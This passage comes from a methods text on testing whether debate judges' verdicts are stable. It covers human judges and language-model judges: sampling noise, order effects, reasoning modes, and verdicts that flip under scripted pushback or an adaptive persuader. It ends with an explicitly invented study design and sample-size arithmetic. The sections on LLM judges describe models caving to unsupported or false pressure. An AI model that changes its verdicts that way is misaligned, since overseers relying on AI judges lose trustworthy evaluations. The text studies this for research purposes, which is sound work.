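For forecasts, He and colleagues could check the final probabilities against what happened. Setups with slopes further from zero were less accurate. This counts against the idea that the models had merely started out too cautious, since growing surer would have made them more accurate. He and colleagues did not find the same link for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are erratic. ChangeMyView had no correct answers to check against. The slopes are therefore hardest to interpret on the questions of opinion that most resemble the congestion charge.

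### How much a judge's probability should move

Over several waves, a researcher can also compare how much judges' probabilities move with how much certainty the judges gain. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the stated probability b. They measure uncertainty as b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is one half and zero when the judge is certain. For a Bayesian whose first probability is right on average, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

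Two judges might both go from 0.5 to 0.8 over four waves.

| Stated probabilities | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.77 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 |

The second judge swings back and forth without becoming any surer than the first. If many judges did this, they would be overreacting to what they read, forgetting what they had read before, or answering at random.

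The identity follows from the martingale property. If a judge moves from b to c, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(c − b)² − [b(1 − b) − c(1 − c)] = (2b − 1)(b − c).

The first factor is fixed once the judge has stated b, and the second has an expected value of zero, so the product averages zero. The product is positive when the judge moves toward 0.5 and negative when she moves away from it. Entrenched judges gain certainty with too little movement. A judge who goes from 0.7 to 0.9 in four equal steps has a movement of 0.01, although her uncertainty falls by 0.12.

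The two quantities need to match only on average. Suppose a person states the probability that two fair coin tosses will both land heads, and updates it after each toss. She starts at 0.25. If the first toss lands tails, she drops to zero and her movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 0.5 and then goes to zero or one, for a movement of 5/16. None of these paths matches her initial uncertainty of 3/16, but the average over the four equally likely outcomes does. An erratic path from a single judge is therefore weak evidence of poor updating. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 can have up to about a 32% chance of showing a movement of 0.77 or more. A single smooth path is even weaker evidence, because a judge who is waiting for a serious objection may rightly grow a little surer each week that none appears.

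Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the ordinary statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. If movement averages 0.09 per judge, reaching that total takes at least 34 judges. Random error in the reports adds movement and can hide entrenchment, as it can with the slope. An error with a standard deviation of seven percentage points adds about 0.03 over four waves, a third of the first judge's total.

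When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random error would have to be implausibly large to explain this. On average, these forecasters changed their views too much rather than being entrenched, though they had no public verdict to defend and were following the news. In a large sports betting market, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations.

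Neither this test nor the slope detects a judge who has stopped listening. If the council member says 0.8 in every wave whatever she reads, her movement is zero, her uncertainty does not fall and her changes have no slope, so she passes both tests. Augenblick and Rabin note that a person who ignores a piece of evidence looks the same as one who never received it. The tests can find judges who keep talking themselves into greater certainty, but to find those who have become immovable, the researcher still needs to withdraw an argument or add a new one.

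### Probabilities on questions of value

A forecaster's probability refers to an event that will or will not happen. The meaning is less clear when the council member gives the congestion charge a probability of 0.8. If she thinks there is a right answer but is unsure what it is, both tests apply in principle, although nobody will ever announce the answer. She may instead mean that she supports the charge fairly strongly, and a rating of support does not have to obey the rules of probability.

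Ratings could still be useful if they reflect the benefit she expects from the charge. Her expectation of a quantity should also not change in a predictable direction, so the slope test still applies, but the identity does not hold in the same form. Augenblick and Rabin show that any path of expectations, however erratic, can be likely for a Bayesian unless the researcher also knows how uncertain the Bayesian is about the quantity.

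Reflection may also change the council member's values rather than improve her estimate of a fixed answer. If she comes to care more about the cleaners each time she thinks about them, she might be able to predict that she will oppose the charge more strongly next month. This does not violate Bayes' rule, which describes how to learn facts, not how to form values. A positive slope could then come from either an entrenched view or one that is still developing.

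One solution is to ask the judge for the probability of something the researcher can observe, such as whether she will support the charge after reading the full pack. Both tests then have a clear meaning, but she can make her prediction come true by refusing to change her mind. It may be better to ask her what share of the other judges who gave the same verdict today will still hold it after reading the pack. She can't control that outcome, and the researcher can check it.

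## Stability tests when the judge is a language model

Language models are likely to judge most debates. Suppose the city gives the congestion charge debate to a model instead of the council member, and the model decides against the charge on March 1. On March 15 a researcher sends the same transcript in a new session. The model has no memory of its earlier verdict, and it hasn't changed in those two weeks unless its developer has updated it. A retest therefore measures something narrower than it does in people. Someone also has to prompt the model to reflect, by telling it to reason for longer, giving it more text to read or challenging its verdict.

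### What repetition and waiting measure

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 1 the model uses these probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely piece. Most of the variation between repeated verdicts comes from this random choice.

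Sampling noise is much easier to measure in a model than in a person. A researcher can ask a model the same question 50 times in an hour, without disguising it or waiting for the judge to forget it. The verdicts are also independent of one another, which the formula for the accuracy ceiling assumes and human memory usually prevents. The researcher has to turn off caching, which returns a saved reply whenever the same request is repeated, because it would make any judge look perfectly stable.

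Setting the temperature to 0 also produces high stability for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a model that answers in one word gives "against" a probability of 55%. At a temperature of 1, two of its verdicts agree only 50.5% of the time. At 0, it answers "against" every time, although the underlying probability is still 55%.

Waiting matters only if the model changes in the meantime. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that companies update the models they host, sometimes without announcing it. Researchers can miss these updates. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the latest version of a model called Jev and did not record which version answered. If a verdict changes after an update, the researcher has in effect asked a second judge rather than given the first one time to reflect. Comparing releases deliberately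 is cleaner. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does this by using four successive releases of the MiniMax-M2 model as judges.

### Asking the same model again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each on the same material. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two runs.

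| Judge | Is the summary faithful to the article? | Which chatbot did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict on the chatbots in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, while turning off sampling lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with a single ordinary run. These losses are no larger than the usual variation between runs, so although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling harms performance, it is safer to conclude only that it did not make the judges more accurate.

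*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used many more repetitions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the majority verdict for their question. Two runs on the same question would differ about a fifth of the time, close to the rate for people choosing between evenly matched kidney patients. The instability was concentrated in about half of the questions. On the 14 steadiest, only 2.9% of runs departed from the majority.

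These models may also have had little preference between the answers. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, and when the models scored each answer separately, the average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so the 13.6% includes any order effect as well as sampling noise. At a temperature of 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to how the company's computers process requests.

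A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, it took 3 runs for the majority to match with 90% probability and 11 runs to match with 95%. The average hides a large difference between questions. On the 15 less stable ones, 15 runs were enough for only 90%, and even 50 fell short of 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 runs as enough for 95% on these questions, which its detailed results contradict.)

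The binomial formula shows why close questions need so many runs. If a model picks its usual side 76% of the time, the majority of 11 runs will favor that side 97% of the time, but if it picks its usual side 55% of the time, the majority will favor that side only 63% of the time. For a question this close, how often the model picks each side is more informative than the majority verdict.

Running the judge more times does not help when its verdict depends on how the instructions are worded. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

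A model's close calls are visible directly if it reports probabilities. Jev estimates the probability that an answer meets a given criterion. When it judged one set of answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna, a conventional language model in the same study, repeated 71 of 82 verdicts when asked twice.

### Stable verdicts that depend on the order

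Norman and colleagues tested whether consistent judges are also unbiased. They ran 17 models three to five times on each item at temperature 0, and also swapped the order of the two answers. In MT-Bench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies, and in JudgeBench, it picks which of two answers is objectively correct. Reliability is again measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | MT-Bench reliability | MT-Bench verdicts changed by swap | JudgeBench reliability | JudgeBench verdicts changed by swap |
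|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 0.913 | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability of any judge on both tests, but on JudgeBench it changed more than a third of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Almost none of these changes can be noise, because Qwen very rarely changed a verdict when the order stayed the same. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed about as many verdicts as Qwen after a swap, but it was less consistent on exact repeats, so noise probably accounts for some of its changes.

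The swap also gives a more useful limit on accuracy than repetition does. The same answer is correct in either order, so the simple ceiling of (1 + R)/2 applies. Qwen's verdicts agreed across the two orders on 63.3% of JudgeBench items, so its accuracy could be at most 82%, whereas its near-perfect retest reliability would have allowed almost 100%. Its measured accuracy was 64.5%.

Swapping the order of the two sides is harder when the debaters reply to each other, because the reversed transcript would not make sense. The researcher can exchange the labels "Debater A" and "Debater B", but this only tests whether the judge prefers one label. To test the effect of speaking order, she has to run a new debate with the other side going first, and the arguments will then differ too. Simultaneous statements avoid this problem because she can show them to the judge in either order.

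### More reasoning

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models with this reasoning on and off, using 100 moral scenarios that included runaway trolleys, human embryo editing and predictive policing. Madur asked each question three times per mode and compared the majority verdicts.

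| Model | Verdicts changed by reasoning | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

A token is a word or part of a word, so Claude's reasoning was usually a sentence or two. Its 1% figure is therefore very weak evidence that its verdicts would survive serious reflection. Gemini's reasoning setting only went from minimal to low. The higher figures are also hard to interpret, because the three answers within a single mode differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Some of the changes Madur found would therefore have happened without any extra reasoning.

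On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with reasoning. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Some increase was also likely by chance, because Madur had picked those scenarios for their disagreement. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement was practically the same with and without reasoning.

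If reasoning led models to a considered view, irrelevant details should affect their verdicts less. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with four reasoning models on 1,200 cases, changing only the format of the question, such as where the instructions appeared. The models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, only slightly fewer than the 22 to 28% for ordinary models. One of the four, QwQ-32B, often stopped to check its own answer. Its verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time on dilemmas where it always checked and 76.2% where it never did. The paper treats the checking as largely for show. Alternatively, harder dilemmas may have caused both the checking and the disagreement.

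More reasoning can also entrench a verdict. In the slope test by He and colleagues, models tended to become more confident in their first opinion as they reasoned.

### More text and discussion

A researcher can also prompt a model to reflect by adding documents to its input. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side, and that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. A careful judge should sometimes change its view after reading the other side, so these figures alone do not show that anything went wrong. Still, shifts this large make it risky to test a model's reflective stability with documents that favor one side.

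A language model starts afresh in every session, so the researcher can give the same judge the forecast first and the union's letter second, then reverse the order, and repeat each version 20 times to average out the noise. If the model supports the charge in 18 of 20 sessions with one order and 3 of 20 with the other, its verdict depends on the order. With people, who cannot unread a document, she could only put bounds on how often the order changes the verdict.

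How often a model changes its verdict in a discussion also depends on its partner. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated who was at fault in everyday dilemmas. When Claude debated a GPT model, Claude changed 28.2% of its verdicts and the GPT model changed 3.1%. When Claude debated Gemini, each changed about a third of its verdicts. The dilemmas had no answer key, so the GPT model's greater stability in the first pairing does not show that its verdicts were better.

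### Holding on to an answer and giving way to criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked a model a question, recorded its answer and its confidence, and then asked for a final answer. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". This experiment would be impossible with people, because they would remember their first answer even when it was hidden.

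The main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which had to choose the correct latitude for a city from two options. Before its final answer, the researchers told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, from 50 to 100%. In a neutral condition, they hid the other model's answer. The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer.

| Advice from the other model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
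|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Same answer | almost 0% | 0% |
| Opposite answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |

The 12% follows from the published averages and is the baseline variation for this task. When Gemma could see its own answer, that variation disappeared, and its confidence in the answer rose by about 21 percentage points, although it had received no new information.

Simple copying does not explain this, because the model was still processing the question in another experiment. It had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes displayed a wrong answer as its own. It changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time.

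Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident and a model with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

and it should keep its answer. In fact, with its first answer hidden, Gemma changed more often than not unless its confidence was above about 96%. It even gave way to worthless advice. On a question with two options, a model with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin, yet Gemma usually switched when such a model disagreed and its own confidence was below 77%. On average, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice.

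GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their answers more often when those answers were shown to them. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, but the researchers could not test o1-preview for this. These models are old and the questions were about geography, so the effects may differ in size for a current model judging a moral debate.

These two tendencies make any test within a single conversation hard to interpret. The judge may keep its verdict because the verdict is still in the conversation, or reverse it because somebody disagreed, whatever the quality of the argument. The tendencies can also cancel out, so that a judge with both has an ordinary reversal rate. Researchers can separate them by hiding the first verdict in half of the sessions and including challenges that contain no argument. If the judge reverses as often after "I disagree" as after a sound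 objection, its reversals are not evidence of reflection.

### Nine judges under pressure

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested whether nine models kept their verdicts on the same items under repetition, challenges and sustained persuasion. The 14 tasks came from six datasets on subjects such as harmful chatbot replies, toxic language, AI-written text and evasive answers to political questions. For each subject, the judges chose between two verdicts in one version of the task and gave a rating from 1 to 5 in another. A rating counted as changed only if it moved by two or more points.

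The researchers first varied things that should not matter. They repeated the request, added a random string of characters and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. They then challenged the verdict with one of four scripted messages: an expression of mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or a false claim that other reviewers disagreed. In longer tests, they kept up the challenge for ten turns. Finally, they used another language model as a persuader that adapted its arguments to the conversation.

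| Test | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial variation | 2–9% |
| Scripted pushback | 25–71% |
| Adaptive persuader | 62–91% |

The first range runs from the steadiest judge to the least steady. The other two appear to show how the average across the nine judges varied by task. The range for scripted pushback matches the results for false consensus on the two-way tasks. Weaker messages changed as few as 2% of verdicts on some tasks. In the last range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. In a typical conversation with one persuader, about half of the verdicts had changed after ten turns.

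Stability under repetition did not predict stability under pressure. The last column below averages the scripted and adaptive tests.

| Judge | Reasoning | Changed on exact repetition | Changed under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | On | 11.7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 5.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 6.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 6.4% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | Off | 3.1% | 35% |
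| GPT-5.4 | Off | 3.7% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 2.1% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | Off | 4.6% | 58% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge on exact repetition but changed its verdict about half the time under pressure. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least consistent on repetition and the most resistant to pressure. The three judges with reasoning turned on were the most resistant to pressure. This may be a coincidence, since the models differ in many other ways, but the gap between the two versions of Grok also suggests that reasoning increases resistance.

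Five of the datasets had correct labels. On these, 56 to 63% of the changes under scripted pushback went away from the correct label, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. Pressure made the judges less accurate overall, but correct verdicts were not necessarily easier to overturn than incorrect ones. If pressure overturned verdicts at random on a two-way task, a judge that was 70% accurate would make 70% of its changes from correct to incorrect.

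Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items, and under pressure it changes 18 verdicts from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. It has changed 23% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones, and 62 of the 70 unchanged verdicts (89%) are right. A challenge could therefore help identify less reliable verdicts even though it makes the judge's answers worse overall. The researcher would keep the original verdicts and treat the ones that changed as doubtful. To find out whether this works for a particular judge, she needs to know its initial accuracy and the direction of its changes.

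Agreement among the nine models before any pressure best predicted which verdicts would change. The more evenly the models had split on an item, the more often individual judges changed their verdicts on it. The average correlation was 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for the judge's own consistency on repetition and 0.37 for its consistency when the arguments swapped places. Verdicts on harmful replies were also less stable where human annotators had disagreed. Litvinova and colleagues found much the same with doctors. A developer can therefore screen questions by asking several models once each, although models with similar training may agree on the same mistake.

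The researchers chose borderline items, which raises the rates. When they repeated one task on an unselected sample, scripted pushback changed 12 to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29% on the borderline items. The adaptive persuaders changed about 70% of verdicts in both samples. The study had no human baseline, so it is unclear whether people would resist ten turns of such pressure any better.

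The persuader also always argued against the judge's verdict, and nobody argued back. If a model reverses its verdict on the congestion charge after ten unanswered messages from the losing side, the original debate may still have been long enough. A fairer test would give both debaters extra turns.

Verdict stability may also depend on whether the judge and the debaters are the same model. As a persuader, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of verdicts by other companies' models. But Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 19% of its own verdicts and 36% of those by other companies' models.

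### When a panel of judges settles

Some developers use a panel of models that discuss the question before they give a verdict. Each round of discussion costs money, so developers may want to stop once the verdicts have settled. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for when to stop in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Seven copies of a model judge each item separately, then read one another's answers and judge again, for up to ten rounds.

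After each round, the researchers count how many of the seven judges are right on each item and fit a smooth curve to the distribution of judges' accuracy across all the items. They then measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for this round and the previous one (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). The discussion stops when the gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. It usually stopped after four to seven rounds, with accuracy at most about one percentage point lower than after all ten.

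The rule saves money, but the settled verdicts were not always better than a simple vote before the discussion.

| Model and test | One judge | Majority of seven | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLMBar | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, JudgeBench | 63.7% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 59.8% | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench | 78.7% | 81.8% | 74.0% |

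Hu and colleagues prove that discussion beats the initial majority vote under certain assumptions, including that at least one judge starts with the right interpretation of the question. They also assume that the judges' answers are independent once the interpretation is fixed, which is doubtful for seven copies of one model. The losses in the last two rows show that the theorem's conclusion does not always hold in practice.

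By the second round of discussion on JudgeBench, the seven judges on a panel were either all right or all wrong about an item. Gemini's panels were still wrong on almost a third of the items at the end, so near-universal agreement was not a reliable sign of accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' panels, too, judges in the minority tended to give way even when they were right.

As described, the stopping rule also needs an answer key, because it is based on the number of correct judges. For the congestion charge, a researcher could instead count the judges who favor the charge. But the rule compares distributions over many questions, and these can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If ten panels switch from unanimous support to unanimous opposition and ten others do the reverse, the distribution stays the same, so the verdicts count as settled under the rule.

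A better check for a single question is to repeat the whole discussion with new panels. Suppose seven judges start split four to three against the charge and end up unanimously against it. If nine more panels all reach the same verdict, the outcome at least does not depend on chance events in the discussion. If four of the nine end up unanimously in favor, the first panel's unanimity was mostly luck.

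## A complete study design with example numbers

People cannot start afresh as models can, so the researcher has to compare groups treated differently to see how further reading or recording a verdict affects them. The study below and all its results are invented. It tests whether people keep their verdicts on the congestion charge for two weeks, whether they keep them after further reading, and whether recording a verdict makes them more likely to keep it.

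### Four groups of judges

The researcher assigns each judge at random to one of four groups, or arms.

| Arm | First day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Waiting | Read the debate, give a verdict | Give a verdict |
| 2. Reading | Read the debate, give a verdict | Read a balanced pack for an hour, give a verdict |
| 3. No first verdict | Read the debate, do a neutral task | Read the same pack for an hour, give a verdict |
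| 4. Briefing | Read a neutral briefing, give a verdict | Give a verdict |

Every judge considers one question, so one debate cannot affect how a judge reads the next. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate for the same reason. At two weeks, all judges answer the bare question without seeing the debate again.

Another 270 judges read the debate, give a verdict, spend 20 minutes on unrelated tasks and give a second verdict. They then leave the study, so giving the second verdict cannot influence anyone's answer two weeks later.

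The neutral task in arm 3, such as counting each debater's turns, keeps those judges busy while the others decide. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, used the same idea in trials that lasted seconds. People watched two bursts of moving dots, or read two runs of eight numbers, and estimated the average across both. In between, they either made a choice about the first half or pressed a button unrelated to it. Those who had made a choice were less sensitive to the second half.

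The researcher does not ask anyone for an opinion of the charge before the debate, because arm 3 only works if its judges have not recorded one. Asking beforehand could make the estimates more precise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 Americans and found that asking for an opinion twice instead of once typically halved the standard error, which measures the random error in an estimate. The researcher can instead ask the judges whether they drive to work.

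Arms 1 and 2 are identical until the judges come back, so she can wait until then to decide who reads the pack. That way, judges who drop out during the two weeks can't make the two arms different. Some may still quit during the hour of reading, and she should count them as missing from arm 2.

### Reading the results

| Comparison | Result | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict twice: same day and arm 1 | 92% and 84% | 8 points (3 to 13) |
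| Same verdict twice: arm 1 and arm 2 | 84% and 74% | 10 points (3 to 17) |
| Same verdict twice: arm 1 and arm 4 | 84% and 83% | 1 point (−5 to 7) |
| Final verdict against the charge: arm 2 and arm 3 | 62% and 50% | 12 points (4 to 20) |

**Noise.** Eight percent of judges reversed their verdicts when asked again the same day. The true noise floor may be higher, because some judges will have repeated their first answer from memory.

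After two weeks, 16% of judges in arm 1 had reversed their verdicts, so the delay added eight percentage points. Verdicts were almost equally stable in arm 4, whose judges saw no debate. There is therefore little sign that the debaters persuaded judges only temporarily, which should have made arm 1 less stable than arm 4. However, the interval still allows debate verdicts to be up to five points less stable.

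**Reading.** In arm 2, 26% of judges reversed, ten percentage points more than in arm 1. After the earlier correction for slips, the reading changed the views of about 15%. The researcher should ask the judges who reversed what changed their minds. If most mention the union's letter, and the debaters could have made the same point as the letter, the debate probably ended too early.

**The recorded verdict.** On the first day, 70% of the judges in arms 1 and 2 opposed the charge. The researcher assigned judges to arms at random, so about 70% of arm 3 would probably have opposed it too if she had asked them. Arms 2 and 3 then waited equally long and read the same pack. The only planned difference was that arm 2 had recorded a verdict, so the 12-point gap between their final verdicts estimates how much more judges stick to a first verdict when they have recorded it.

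The 12 points are a net figure. In arm 2, 17% of judges abandoned the leading side and 9% joined it. Recording a verdict may have kept judges on both sides from switching, and those effects partly cancel out. On these figures, the final verdict of at least 12% of judges depended on whether they had recorded an earlier one. If the first day's verdicts had split evenly, the effects could have canceled out completely, and the researcher would have needed a one-sided pack.

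She should use arm 1 to determine which side led on the first day. If she used arm 2, a chance surplus of opponents in that arm could decide which side counted as the leader and also raise the arm's final figure. The choice of arm hardly matters with a 70 to 30 split, but it could on a closer question.

Judges who had to record a verdict may have had good reasons to keep it, since they may have read the debate more carefully or remembered it better. Telling every judge at the start to expect questions about the policy would reduce this difference in attention, and a short test of what judges remember would show how much of the difference remained.

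It is also unclear whether recording a verdict made people resist the reading. Judges who recorded no first verdict might have drifted to 50% over the two weeks even without the reading. Testing this requires a fifth arm with no first verdict and no reading. Together with arms 1, 2 and 3, it would form a Solomon four-group design. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* explains that in this design, some people take a test beforehand and some do not, and half of each group receives the treatment.

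Suppose arm 1 ends with 68% against the charge. If arm 5 ends with 56%, recording a verdict makes a 12-point difference whether or not judges read the pack, so it mainly preserves the first impression. If arm 5 also ends with 68%, recording a verdict matters only when judges read the pack. The study needs about 500 judges per arm to distinguish these two results.

### A third wave at six weeks

Six weeks after the debate, the researcher asks arms 1 and 2 the bare question again. For simplicity, suppose everyone answers.

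| | Arm 1 (waiting) | Arm 2 (reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their verdict by two weeks | 43 of 270 (16%) | 70 of 270 (26%) |
| Share of those who keep the new verdict at six weeks | 45% | 70% |
| Lasting changes as a share of the whole arm | 7% | 18% |

If the reversals were pure noise, about half of these judges would keep the new verdict. The 45% in arm 1 is close to that, so most of its reversals look like noise. The 70% in arm 2 suggests that many judges found a reason to switch in the reading and still accepted it a month later.

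However, the judges who changed their verdicts in arm 2 may differ from those who did in arm 1. Perhaps an hour of reading mostly changes the minds of attentive judges, who would keep any new verdict for longer. Random assignment made the two arms comparable, but not necessarily the judges in each arm who changed their verdicts. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) describes this problem, which arises whenever researchers compare groups defined by something the treatment may have affected.

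The last row of the table avoids the problem because it counts everyone in each arm. Lasting changes were 11 points more common in arm 2, with an interval from 6 to 17. This is good evidence that the reading caused lasting changes, but not that the new verdicts were better. The pack may have been misleading, or judges may be sticking to their second recorded verdict as they might have stuck to the first.

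What judges read between waves also affects how stable their verdicts look, so the researcher should ask at each wave what they have read about the charge. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper let people choose their own information during an experiment on health care policy, and the way the issue was first presented to them came to dominate their opinions. If judges in arm 1 read only articles that agree with their verdict, they will look stable for that reason.

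### How many judges

To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of judges needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a study of two arms with no real difference would report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size.

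For 84% against 74%:

n = (1.96 × 0.576 + 0.84 × 0.572)² / 0.10² = 259.

For 62% against 50%:

n = (1.96 × 0.702 + 0.84 × 0.697)² / 0.12² = 267.

About 270 judges per arm are therefore enough for either comparison. If a quarter drop out, the researcher must recruit 270/0.75 = 360 per arm, or 1,440 in all, plus the 270 same-day judges. UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* shows how to calculate the sample size with the function power.prop.test in R, a free statistics program.

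Reading time would be a large part of the cost. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid people $4.50 to judge one debate about a detective story in a 15-minute session. At that rate, the first sessions would cost about $7,700 and the reading time in arms 2 and 3 about $9,700, not counting fees and follow-up questions.

Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so making two raises the overall risk. Holm's correction requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025 and the other below 0.05. Both differences in the example pass (p = 0.004 and p = 0.005). The researcher would need about 325 completers per arm for 80% power to detect the 12-point gap at the 0.025 level.

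A pull of 12 points may also be too large. If arm 3 started at 70%, reading lowered opposition by 20 points there and by only eight in arm 2, so recording a verdict reduced the effect by 60%. Jordan and colleagues found that asking for an opinion first reduced the effects in their experiments by only 20% on average, with an interval from 11.5 to 28.5%. A 20% reduction here would produce a gap of four points between the arms, which would take about 2,450 judges per arm to detect.

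The direction of the effect is also uncertain. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020), an earlier set of six studies, found little or no bias from asking for opinions first. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) found that persuasive arguments had larger effects when people had already given an opinion, perhaps because being asked again prompted them to revise it. All these studies measured opinions within a single survey, so the results could differ after two weeks and an hour of reading. A small pilot would show how many judges return and how evenly they split, but it would not settle the size of the effect.

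Published debate studies have been too small to detect effects like these. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and they analyzed 507 across five conditions. With about 100 people per condition, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more between two conditions.

Subgroup analyses need still more people. Liu and colleagues tested whether four manipulative styles of argument, such as needless jargon, swayed judges. Across all 369 people, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side that used them. The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant because few judges saw each style. In this study, 270 judges per arm are probably too few to show whether the influence of a recorded verdict differs between drivers and bus passengers.

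### If each judge sees several questions

Rahman and colleagues' judges completed an average of 8.8 debates each, which yields far more verdicts per person. But a careless judge will be inconsistent on most questions, so six verdicts from one person tell the researcher less than one verdict from each of six people. If m is the number of questions per judge and ρ is the correlation between outcomes from the same judge, the number of verdicts needed grows by a factor of

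1 + (m − 1)ρ.

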